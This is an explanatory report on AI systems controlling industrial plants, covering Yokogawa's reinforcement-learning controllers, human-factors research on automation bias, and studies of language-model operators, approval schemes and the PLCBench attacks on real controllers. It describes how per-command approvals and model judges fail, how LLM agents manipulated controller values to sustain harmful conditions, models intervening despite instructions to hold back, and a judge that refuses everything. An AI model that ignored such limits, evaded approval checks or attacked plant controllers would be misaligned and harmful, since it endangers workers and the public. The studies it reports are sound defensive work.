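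Two valves were difficult to control automatically. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the column, and neither ordinary feedback control nor a more advanced predictive controller worked well enough, so experienced operators judged how far to open each valve and entered the values by hand. Yokogawa (2022) gave this job to FKDPP, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

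The trial and error took place in a simulator that the engineers built from the plant's design data. They then checked the resulting controller against past operating records, including how it would have responded when problems occurred, and ran it on live data to see whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system during this stage. The AI took over the valves only after that, and controlled them for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

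The conventional control system still ran the rest of the process. The plant kept its interlocks, emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, and the companies planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa reports that people only had to monitor the column and that all products met the standards for sale.

A member of the production team recalled that operators monitoring the AI phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls are good evidence that the operators were paying attention. They are also a little worrying, because an operator who must call someone before stopping a machine lacks full authority to stop it. The AI's moves were sound, and the operators eventually relaxed. If a later version makes an equally strange move that is wrong, the same operators may be slower to call.

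### A year without problems

After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed control of the column and ran for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it. The AI had kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and had held the liquid level with 40% less steam than manual control. The companies also say it reduced operators' stress and opportunities for human error.

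Yokogawa's two accounts of the maintenance shutdown are not quite consistent. The 2023 announcement cites as a benefit that the same model could still be used even though the plant had changed. According to the later account, a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. The difference matters for safety because one version's track record does not automatically apply to the next.

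A year without problems is also a short time for judging rare failures. If dangerous control failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *λt* is about 3, so a record of no failures in *t* years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

*λ* ≈ 3 / *t*

For the 35-day trial, that is about 31 failures a year, and for a full year of operation it is three. The steam-heated vessel in the earlier example had a control failure once in ten years. To show from its operating record alone that an AI is at least that reliable, a plant would need to run it unchanged for 30 years without a failure. One of the ENEOS staff put the AI's reliability at "100%", which no record of this length can support. The interlocks and shutoff devices justify more confidence than the record does, because they work whether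 or not the AI is reliable.

Another reason the staff gave for not worrying was that they could stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. Normal operation is automatic for most of the plant, but for these two valves it presumably means an operator opening and closing them by hand, since the plant had never managed to automate them any other way. The fallback at Yokkaichi depends on a skill that the operators have largely stopped using, whereas Google's operators can fall back on automatic rules.

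### Direct control in 2026

The next large step was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) put several FKDPP agents in direct control of acid gas removal, which uses a chemical solution to strip carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and solution and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures.

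Such projects may soon become more common. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI runs inside the controller that handles the ordinary control loops, and operators follow it from their usual station, as Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) describes. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Each plant will still need a model trained for its own process, but not a separate computer for the AI.

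Running the AI on the same controller as normal control is convenient, but it makes the two somewhat less independent than in Google's arrangement, where a local system checks commands that the AI sends remotely. The AI and normal control can fail together, so the plant relies more heavily on its separate safety system.

None of these systems is a language model. Google's uses neural networks trained on cooling data, and FKDPP learns to control one process. Neither reads instructions or work orders, so an attacker cannot mislead them by hiding text in a document, though false sensor readings could still do so. They also cannot do anything outside their assigned task. A language model can do much more, including read manuals, write code and use other software, so it can go wrong in more ways.

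There is much less evidence of direct control by language models. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. None gave a language model autonomous control of high-risk functions, such as emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler. Four let a model act by itself in low-risk roles, such as adjusting comfort settings. None reported sustained operation in a working building.

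Of the 15 studies that were mainly about control, 12 took place only in simulation. One case study of a hospital's chillers is presented as a field study, but its methods section shows that the researchers evaluated the system in a simulator, where it beat an expert baseline by only 1.9%. The best real-world evidence comes from an office where a model chose temperature settings for about seven and a half weeks over two periods and cut energy use by 47.9%, with people still in the loop. A bad temperature setting in an office makes people uncomfortable for a while, so the trial provides little evidence about plants where a bad setting could start a fire.

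The review is a better guide to what researchers had tried than to what current models can do. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are several generations old, and Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that peer-reviewed work lags behind engineering practice. A company could already have gone further without publishing. The Yokogawa deployments show direct AI control in hazardous plants, but they don't contradict the review because they use a different kind of system.

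Some obstacles will remain even for better models. One control system in the review took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to choose which chillers to run but too slow for loops that must respond in less than a second. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, therefore favour using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and limits, while a conventional controller keeps the process stable from moment to moment.

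Du and Chan also set out when this arrangement should be stable. Suppose the ideal settings are *θ*\* and the model supplies *θ*\* + *δ*, where *δ* is its error. If the controller's output changes smoothly with its settings, the resulting error in the command, Δ*κ*, obeys

‖Δ*κ*‖ ≤ *L* ‖*δ*‖

where *L* measures how strongly the controller reacts to a change in settings. If a controller opens a steam valve by 2% for every degree of difference between the target and the actual temperature, a target that is five degrees too high adds at most 10% to the opening. A controller that can tolerate disturbances of that size will remain stable.

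But nothing in a language model guarantees that its error stays within five degrees. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable, and they call the result a design template, not a theorem. A fixed limit on the target, enforced outside the model, can provide the guarantee the model lacks. Someone also has to check that every target inside the limit is safe, because a controller can hold a vessel steadily at a dangerous temperature.

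Companies are preparing to give agents wider roles anyway. Hitachi (2026) and the chip designer NVIDIA plan a platform on which several AI agents would coordinate and control equipment from different manufacturers, including in mission-critical settings. It has not been deployed yet. Emerson's new agents for power and water plants seem closer to the advisory role that Google started with. They help operators resolve problems faster, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026).

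Agents can also gain control of machinery through security work. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained to defend an industrial network. The agent can restart a running water-tank process when it infers from six counts of network traffic that there may be an intruder, but it receives no reading of the water level. The researchers tested it only on an emulated network with two tanks and left operational safety for future work. In a real plant, a false alarm could interrupt a process that was running normally.

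### From operating to watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this shift in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, and those tend to be the hardest. Operators must watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. But because they no longer run the process themselves, they get out of practice and know less about its current state. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

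Bainbridge also doubted that a person can properly check a computer installed because it decides better or faster than people. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. The nervous operators at Yokkaichi were doing roughly this. They could see that the valve movements were unusual but couldn't tell whether the movements were wrong.

People find it hard to keep watching for rare events. In an experiment by Norman Mackworth (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. These rates do not apply directly to control room staff, who have more varied work and alarms to help them. But staff at a plant that runs smoothly for months have far less to notice than Mackworth's volunteers did.

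Reliable automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to perform two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. They caught nearly all of them when watching the engine was their only task. Divided attention was therefore a large part of the problem, and companies that automate a process usually give the operator other work.

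Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with an aid that announced important events. All the students could also see gauges that were always correct. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of those events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

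The students were beginners, and a plant operator has more training and more to lose. But the result is still relevant to any plan in which a person approves an AI agent's commands, because many students did not use correct information that was already on the screen. Another gauge would help an approver only if the job required them to read it before seeing the agent's recommendation.

### How skills fade

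Evidence about lost skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position and working out what to do next. If plant operators are similar, an operator at Yokkaichi would probably remember how to enter a valve setting but might struggle to judge which setting the column needed during a snowstorm.

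A medical study suggests that this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only a few months on each side. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

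People can also learn from automation. Google's operators learned better cooling practices from the AI, and were surprised to see it use winter weather to produce colder water. Staff at Yokkaichi said they could learn from watching valve movements that no human would have tried. But they could recognise what was new because they already knew the column well, whereas a trainee who has never run it manually has nothing to compare the AI's actions with. The experienced staff are retiring, which was one of JSR's reasons for wanting the AI.

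### What automation does better

Having operators enter valve settings has its own risks. For example, an operator who adjusted two valves every 15 minutes would make about 70,000 entries a year. Even if only one in 10,000 were wrong, that would be seven errors, all of which direct AI control would prevent. The AI can also move both valves at once, which a person cannot do, and it does not get tired at the end of a 12-hour shift. Where a process can become dangerous within seconds, only an automatic system can respond in time. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps responded correctly, and the operators turned them down.

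Automation can therefore be worth having even if it makes people less attentive. The flight experiment shows roughly how good it has to be. If an aid announces a share *r* of all dangerous events, and people respond to every announcement but miss 41% of the rest, the share they miss altogether is

*m* = 0.41 × (1 − *r*)

When *r* is about 93%, this equals the 3% that people missed without an aid. An aid that announces 99% of events reduces the misses to 0.4%, about a seventh of the rate without it. A good aid can easily announce 99% of ordinary faults, which its designers anticipated and it has often encountered.

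Catastrophes are more likely to come from the remaining events. A fault that nobody anticipated may not trigger an announcement, and an attacker who controls the aid can suppress one. In those cases *r* is zero, and a person who has learned to rely on the aid misses 41% of events instead of 3%. A company's minor accidents could then fall every year while its protection against the worst ones weakened, and the company would not see the change in its safety statistics until one of the worst accidents happened.

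The plant can reduce this danger without giving up the AI. It can rely on interlocks and safety systems that work whether or not anyone is paying attention to guard against the hazards that could kill many people. It can also have operators run the process by hand on a regular schedule to maintain their skills. If Yokkaichi did this for one day in 30, the saving in steam would fall from 40% to a little under 39%. Practice on quiet days would not prepare operators for rare faults, but they could train for those in the simulator where the AI learned to control the column, including faults that the real column has never had.

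## Language models as plant operators: tests of five ways to check their commands

Almost no published trials have put language models in control of hazardous equipment, but researchers can use a simulated plant to test them on faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real one. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had four language models operate a simulated plant and compared five ways of checking each command before it took effect.

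### The plant and the agent's powers

The simulated plant turns isopropanol, a common solvent, into about four tonnes of acetone an hour, with hydrogen as a by-product. A heated reactor makes the acetone, and a distillation column separates it from the leftover isopropanol. Eight ordinary control loops hold temperatures, pressures and levels near their set points. The plant has 22 alarms and a spare for each of five pumps.

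Eleven safety functions work separately from normal control. Each compares a pressure, temperature or level with a limit and overrides certain valves or pumps when the limit is crossed. Six of them also stop the whole plant. All eleven act on the plant's true condition, so a faulty sensor can give the control system and the agent wrong readings without affecting the safety functions. In this respect they are more reliable than a real safety system, whose own sensors can fail.

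The agent can change a set point within a fixed range, change the production rate, start a spare pump, request an extra operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can send up to three commands at a time. It cannot move a valve directly, change a safety limit or bypass a safety function. These restrictions matter more for catastrophic risk than any of the five checks, because they rule out the worst case for the steam-heated vessel, in which the agent could disable the safety system.

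Vyas and Mercangöz built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leaking tank and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. Faults that would eventually stop the plant lasted longer than the plant could run with them, so the agent could not succeed just by waiting.

### Five arrangements

All commands had to be in the right format and within the permitted ranges. The five arrangements differ in what happened next:

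- No further check. The first valid plan went to the plant.
- A language-model judge. A second call to the same model read the plan and the evidence for it, and accepted or rejected it.
- A simulation. A copy of the plant ran the plan 30 minutes ahead. If no plan would restore normal operation, the best one could still go through, provided it did better than doing nothing.
- Fixed rules. An ordinary program compared the plan with written requirements.
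- Fixed rules plus projected consequences. The program also rejected plans that would cross a safety limit within 30 minutes, or come much closer to one than doing nothing would.

After a rejection, the agent could propose another plan, up to four in total. If the judge or the rules rejected all four, the agent changed nothing.

The fixed rules come from a framework that Vyas and Mercangöz helped to write. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework, which requires the agent to submit a structured record with each proposed action. The program checks that the record is complete, that the evidence it cites exists and is current, that it addresses the relevant hazard, and that the agent has authority to take the action and has followed the procedure. The program rejects a plan that fails any one of these checks, however good the rest of it is. In OperAItor, the model's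 own diagnosis does not count as evidence, so the agent cannot justify opening a valve by asserting that the pressure is high.

Misra and colleagues use a fixed program, not a language model, to decide these questions. The program returns the same verdict on the same record every time, and an engineer can trace a rejection to a particular rule. But people write the rules, and a missing procedure or a wrong limit will produce a wrong verdict just as consistently.

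### Fewer stops, mostly without the checks

With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With an agent, the number of stops was:

| Model | No check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules plus projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
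| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

For the first three models, nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent. Each model had 7 stops with no check and 5 to 8 with a check. In many of the recoveries, the agent started the spare for a failed pump, which a simple automatic changeover could also do.

The checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted, although this version of the test also used a different method to diagnose faults. In one scenario, the tank that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the target level for that tank, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulation, the agent cut production and adjusted a temperature, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. In another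 scenario, the unchecked agent kept making changes until it upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped after the original fault had gone.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, shows the largest effect. When a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the fixed rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Blocking bad commands probably doesn't explain this difference. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record and getting specific feedback on rejected attempts may have led the model to a useful command. The arrangements with fixed rules also used a language model for planning, which may have helped.

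Each combination ran only once, so the small differences mean little. If the judge had no effect on Llama and two scenarios differed by chance, both would go against the judge one time in four. The drop from 13 to 7 is harder to attribute to chance, because six chance differences would all favour the rules only one time in 64.

The fixed rules also call for caution because the rule files for this plant include the 20 test scenarios. A real plant's rules would not include a fault that nobody had foreseen. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted a prepared improper proposal in each scenario. The rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a safety function, and let eight through.

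### Why a second model is a weak judge

The judge approved some plans that led to a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. It was the same model as the agent, so it could easily make the same mistakes about the plant.

Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and the judge approves one bad plan in ten. If their errors are independent, one plan in 100 is both bad and approved. If half of the bad plans come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, and the judge approves all of those, 5.5 plans in 100 are both bad and approved. This is another common-cause failure, where the shared component is a model instead of a power supply. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about agents that review plant designs. It says that a reviewer built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent, and that its output is evidence for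 a human reviewer, not verification.

Giving the agent more information is not a reliable substitute for a check either. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six failed scenarios with extra material, such as an operating manual, and tried a larger model, GPT-5 mini, but the results did not consistently improve. In several runs, both models kept issuing commands to draw more liquid from a tank that was already running dry.

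### A stop means that protection worked

In this study, a plant stop usually means that the safety system worked, though a few other causes, such as a failure of the simulation software, also count as stops. The study therefore measures lost production, not injury. Vyas and Mercangöz put the total loss without an agent at $399,000, of which $360,000 is an assumed charge of $20,000 for each of the 18 stops. None of the 20 scenarios involves a safety function failing and the vessel bursting.

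The number of stops still affects safety somewhat, because each stop is a demand on the safety system. If that system fails on one demand in 100, then 18 stops lead to 0.18 accidents on average and 7 stops lead to 0.07. An agent with 7 stops therefore provides some protection as a protection layer, but its failure probability is roughly 7/18, or 0.4, compared with the 0.1 usually credited to a human operator. The comparison is rough because the scenarios are not a random sample of faults and no human operators took the same test, so they might have done no better.

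Some of the scenarios may have been impossible to fix with the actions the agent was allowed to take. In four of them, the condenser, which cools vapour at the top of the column, lost most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each permitted action on its own and found none that would have kept the plant within its limits, though a combination might have worked. If not, the right response was to shut down in an orderly way or call for help, and an agent whose only measure of success is continued production has little reason to do either. A person at the site might also have been able to restore the cooling water, which was not among the agent's permitted actions.

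### The clock that stopped

The simulated plant was paused while the models worked, but in a real plant, time spent on a check reduces the time left to act. GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with the fixed rules and 118 with the simulation check. Mistral 7B, running on the researchers' own hardware, took nearly seven minutes with the simulation check.

One of the pump failures stops the plant in about seven minutes, and in a separate test the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm that fault. Mistral's command would have arrived after the plant had stopped. Faster computers would help, but there would still be a trade-off between speed and thoroughness. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains that rule checks take almost no time but cannot determine whether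 the plant will respond as intended. For example, a temperature target may be within its permitted range but out of reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can catch this, but running it delays the command.

The simulation in OperAItor was also an exact copy of the plant, which no real plant has. A real plant's simulation would have to work from estimates of the plant's condition, based on imperfect sensors, and would itself be wrong in places.

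A plant also needs a fallback for when the checks take too long. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by some of the same researchers, a safety system takes over if the agents have not produced an acceptable plan within a set time. OperAItor instead leaves things as they are after rejecting a fourth plan. Letting the safety system take over is safer, as long as the plant has a safe state it can reach.

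### Larger models on another plant

The four models in OperAItor are small, and stronger ones might need less checking. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested three more capable models (Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Like the OperAItor models, they could change set points and use prepared procedures but could not move valves directly.

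When language models operated the plant, three of 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 under basic control with no supervisor. The plant's full conventional control system had no shutdowns in 39 runs, and a simple script with nine rules also had none. The models were much better than the script at naming the cause of a fault, which may matter more for faults that no rule covers.

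The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the basic controls were sufficient on their own, despite being told to hold back and given an accurate forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 made five changes over about six hours, which drained a vessel until the plant shut down.

The commands that led to the three shutdowns had all passed the checks. The program simulated each command separately, six hours ahead, but the problems developed over 10 to 22 hours from the combined effects of several commands. A person who approves commands one at a time would have the same difficulty, because each of GLM-5.2's five changes could look reasonable to someone who did not consider how earlier changes were still affecting the plant.

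### The same command can be safe or dangerous

A check can also fail because it lacks information that the decision depends on. For example, some machines have a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a person reaching in. A command to run such a machine at 100 revolutions a minute is acceptable if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but the same command could injure someone if something is blocking the beams.

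Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, assembled 15 pairs of cases like this from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In each pair the command is the same, but the machine's condition differs, and so does the right answer. Four language models judged every case with the command alone, then with the machine's rules added, and then with its current condition as well. A model scored a pair only if it got both cases right:

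| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and the machine's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed all 50 cases and Mistral Small refused them all. Because 33 of the cases were unsafe, Mistral Small was right 66% of the time and Mistral 7B 34%, though neither could tell safe cases from dangerous ones. A company that tested its judge mainly on dangerous commands could easily mistake constant refusal for good judgement until operators got tired of the refusals and switched the judge off.

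A model needed to know the machine's condition to answer correctly, but that information was not always enough, and Llama 3.1 still refused 94% of the cases. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, but it was bound to, because Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to define the right answers. Their test is small, they wrote most of it themselves, and they sent no commands to a real or simulated machine. The scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

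### Why no judge can pass on the command alone

The result for judges who see only the command can be proved, so it does not depend on the sample. Call the command *c* and the machine's two conditions *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. The right answer is to allow *c* in *s*<sub>1</sub> and refuse it in *s*<sub>2</sub>.

A judge who sees only the command receives exactly the same input in both cases. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, that answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. If the judge answers at random, allowing the command with probability *q*, the chance of being right is *q* in the first case and 1 − *q* in the second. The expected number of right answers is therefore

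*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

out of two, whatever *q* is. The judge can still get both right by luck, with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than a quarter. That accounts for the few pairs that Llama and Qwen scored without knowing the machine's condition. Their answers to those commands varied from one attempt to the next. Adding the rules does not change the argument, since the rules are the same in both cases.

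Taukoor and colleagues apply the proof to language models, but it applies equally to a human approver who is shown only the command. A supervisor with 30 years' experience who is asked to approve running the machine at 100 revolutions a minute, but cannot see the machine or its readings, can do no better than chance on such a pair. Experience does help with commands that are wrong in every condition, such as a speed that would destroy the machine.

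An agent's explanation does not necessarily solve the problem. If a sensor is stuck or an attacker controls the agent, its report that the curtain is clear may be as uninformative as the screens at Natanz, and the proof applies again. The approver needs to look at a reading that does not come through the agent. People with an automated aid often fail to look at such readings.

The reading also has to be current. Suppose, for illustration, that workers interrupt the light curtain at random, six times an hour on average. The chance of at least one interruption between an approval and the machine's start *t* hours later is 1 − e<sup>−6*t*</sup>, which is 39% after five minutes and about 0.2% after one second. Taukoor and colleagues therefore call for a final check against the rules and the machine's trusted current condition, protection against changes between that check and the action, and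 independent interlocks in the controller. No person could do the final check fast enough for most machines, but a light curtain wired to stop the motor does it continuously.

### An approval that works once

Even a well-informed approval is of little use if the agent can then send a different command. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this for AI agents that run laboratory instruments. Nobody has implemented the design yet, but the same idea could apply to set points in a plant.

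LAP sorts operations by hazard. Emergency stops are always allowed, and routine, reversible operations need no approval. An operation that is costly or uses up an irreplaceable sample needs a person's approval or a standing permission. For hazardous operations, such as those involving lasers or high pressure, a designated safety authority must sign the approval, and the instrument must report that its interlocks are in place.

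The approval contains a digital fingerprint calculated from the instrument, the operation and the exact settings. Before acting, the instrument's software calculates the fingerprint of the command it receives and refuses the command if that fingerprint does not match the one in the approval. An approval to heat a sample to 100°C therefore cannot be used to heat it to 110°C, or to heat something on another instrument. Each approval has a serial number and an expiry time. The software records the number once it has used the approval and rejects the approval if the number appears again, so each human decision permits only one action.

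This gives firm control over which command runs, but it cannot ensure that the approver decides well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an approver who signs without reading defeats the system. They want approvers to see the actual settings and the hazards in readable form, and they expect frequent requests to cause fatigue. A system that acts every five minutes, as Google's cooling AI does, would generate 288 requests a day. For frequent operations that are costly but not hazardous, they recommend standing permissions, which amounts to setting limits in advance instead of judging each action.

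Some dangerous commands may never reach the approver, because a laboratory that labels a hazardous operation as routine, through carelessness or to save time, no longer needs approval for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest minimum hazard classes for each type of instrument, so that outsiders could at least detect a label that is too low. Approving each step also does not guarantee that the sequence is safe, as the shutdowns on the Tennessee Eastman process showed. LAP leaves that problem to separate software that coordinates the laboratory.

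The fingerprint covers the command but not the condition of the machine. If a supervisor approves 100 revolutions a minute while the light curtain is clear, the approval remains valid if someone reaches in a moment later. The design could make approvals lapse when certain readings change, but something would still have to take those readings when the machine acts. An attacker who controls the instrument's software can also bypass the approval and falsely report that the interlocks are in place. For that reason, Zhu and colleagues keep physical interlocks as the final safeguard.

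## AI agents that were not given control: laboratory tests and the incidents of 2026

Approval rules cannot restrain an agent that breaks into a plant's network, but the agent may still lack the scarce expertise needed to make industrial equipment do a specific thing. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say AI is now lowering this barrier while also giving defenders new tools. Many such experts work for companies that sell protection, so independent tests are more useful.

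### Real controllers and simulated processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that can reach an industrial controller over a network can use that access to cause a lasting physical effect. The study connected four real commercial controllers to computer simulations of four processes involving tank levels and temperatures. Because the processes were simulated, no run could damage anything.

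Each agent started with network access to one controller, a description of the process, and an instruction to cause a harmful condition and sustain it for 30 seconds. It received some readings from the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of the controller's stored values affected the process.

Five language models each attempted all 16 pairings of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs of up to 100 actions each. A fixed program judged the results from its own records, so an agent's claim of success did not count.

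| Stage reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 240 |
| Obtained a usable reading from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that the process depended on | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents therefore succeeded in 31% of runs. In most of the failed runs, the agent either never obtained a usable reading (98 runs) or influenced the process but did not sustain the harmful condition (62 runs).

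Results varied widely around the average. Each model made three attempts at each pairing, and of the 80 sets of three, 42 had no successes and 12 had three. If every run had an independent 31% chance of success, about 26 sets would have no successes and two or three sets would have three. An agent that failed once was likely to fail again at the same task, so repeated attempts would help an attacker less than the average suggests. But for each of the 16 pairings, at least one model succeeded, so a plant cannot rely on having a controller that most models fail to use.

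### Why an accepted command is not yet physical harm

A controller can accept a command that has no physical effect. The value it writes may have no role in the process, or the control program may replace it in the next cycle. If the value does affect the process, the controller's normal feedback works against the change, and protective logic may also intervene.

Harm also usually takes time. In the Process Safety Leadership Group's fuel tank example, 30 seconds of filling at full speed raises the level by only two centimetres. An intruder has to keep the process moving in the wrong direction for much longer than it takes to send a command. In PLCBench, 40 of the 115 runs that held an abnormal state for five seconds did not sustain the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

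When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings from the process, the number that sustained the harmful condition rose from 38 to 57. The extra readings did not change how many agents could communicate with the controller. The detailed data that helps operators control a process safely can also help an intruder control it dangerously.

A plan that looks convincing is weaker evidence of danger than a test on a running controller. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems from information about the targets. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts, while others did much worse. Frenos thinks a better setup would have improved the results. But nobody carried out the plans, and in PLCBench almost half of the agents that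 affected the process failed to complete their task.

### What the test assumed and left out

PLCBench begins after a break-in. The chance that an attack causes harm is roughly

*P*(harm) = *P*(access) × *P*(effect | access) × *P*(protection fails | effect)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 31% is an estimate of the middle term for these laboratory processes. If an intruder reached the controller in one attempt out of 20, and nothing further protected the process, the overall chance would be about 1.6%. (The one in 20 is illustrative.)

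The test did not include the last term, because there was no independent safety system for the agents to defeat. The protective logic ran in the same controller as normal control, and it did not cover every harmful condition. In two of the processes, the harmful range began slightly below the limit at which protection acted. In the other two, the danger was a combination of conditions, such as a tank that was both nearly full and hot, which limits on single readings did not prevent.

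If such a system failed on one demand in 100, it would reduce the 31% to about 0.3%, provided that the agent could not reach it and its limits covered the harmful condition. A safety system with the same limits as the controllers in the test would have missed some of the conditions they missed, however reliable it was.

The test also had no operators, and Zhou and colleagues did not study equipment damage or effects on a whole plant. Successful agents typically needed about 40 actions, many of them trial and error. In a real plant, failed attempts might set off alarms or move equipment in ways that someone nearby would notice. The intruders in Saudi Arabia gave themselves away by accidentally shutting down the refinery. Anyone who noticed would still need enough time to respond, and the test did not measure how much they would have.

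Some of the test's other limits make the agents look less capable than a real attacker might be. The agents stopped after 100 actions, while human intruders have stayed in networks for months. More capable models have also come out since the test.

The key switches that could have protected the Saudi plant's safety controllers probably would not have stopped these agents. The switches block changes to a controller's program, but the agents changed only values that the controller accepts while running. Operators may need to adjust some of these values during normal work.

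### How much protection obscurity gives

Industrial controllers from different manufacturers communicate in different ways, which caused much of the agents' initial difficulty. To see how much this mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran the four processes on a software controller with a single interface. The agents changed a value that the process depended on in all 60 of those runs, and sustained the harmful condition in 30.

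The unfamiliar interfaces seem to have reduced the success rate from 50% to 31%. This is less than a twofold reduction, while safety engineers usually expect a protection layer to reduce risk at least tenfold. The comparison with the software controller is imperfect because that controller may have been easier to use for other reasons. It still supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that obscurity slows agents down but is not a lasting barrier.

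They also conclude that attackers now need less expertise in advance. The creators of Stuxnet, for example, needed detailed knowledge of their target beforehand, but an agent can work out some of it during the attack by trying actions and watching how the process responds.

It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the laboratory. The simulated processes had one controller and a few tanks or heaters, while a refinery has many connected control loops and physical effects that may take hours to appear. An agent that can overheat a simulated tank may not be able to cause an explosion in a refinery. But a small waterworks is closer to the laboratory setup and less likely to have a specialist who would notice something odd.

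Zhou and colleagues recommend four kinds of defence, none of which they tested:

- Restrict the network connections used for engineering work to approved computers, verify who is using them where the equipment allows it, and watch for failed connection attempts.
- Limit which values each user can change, and reject changes that conflict with the current state of the process.
- Protect against dangerous combinations and the ranges just below existing limits, with safety mechanisms that do not depend on values an intruder could change through the same controller.
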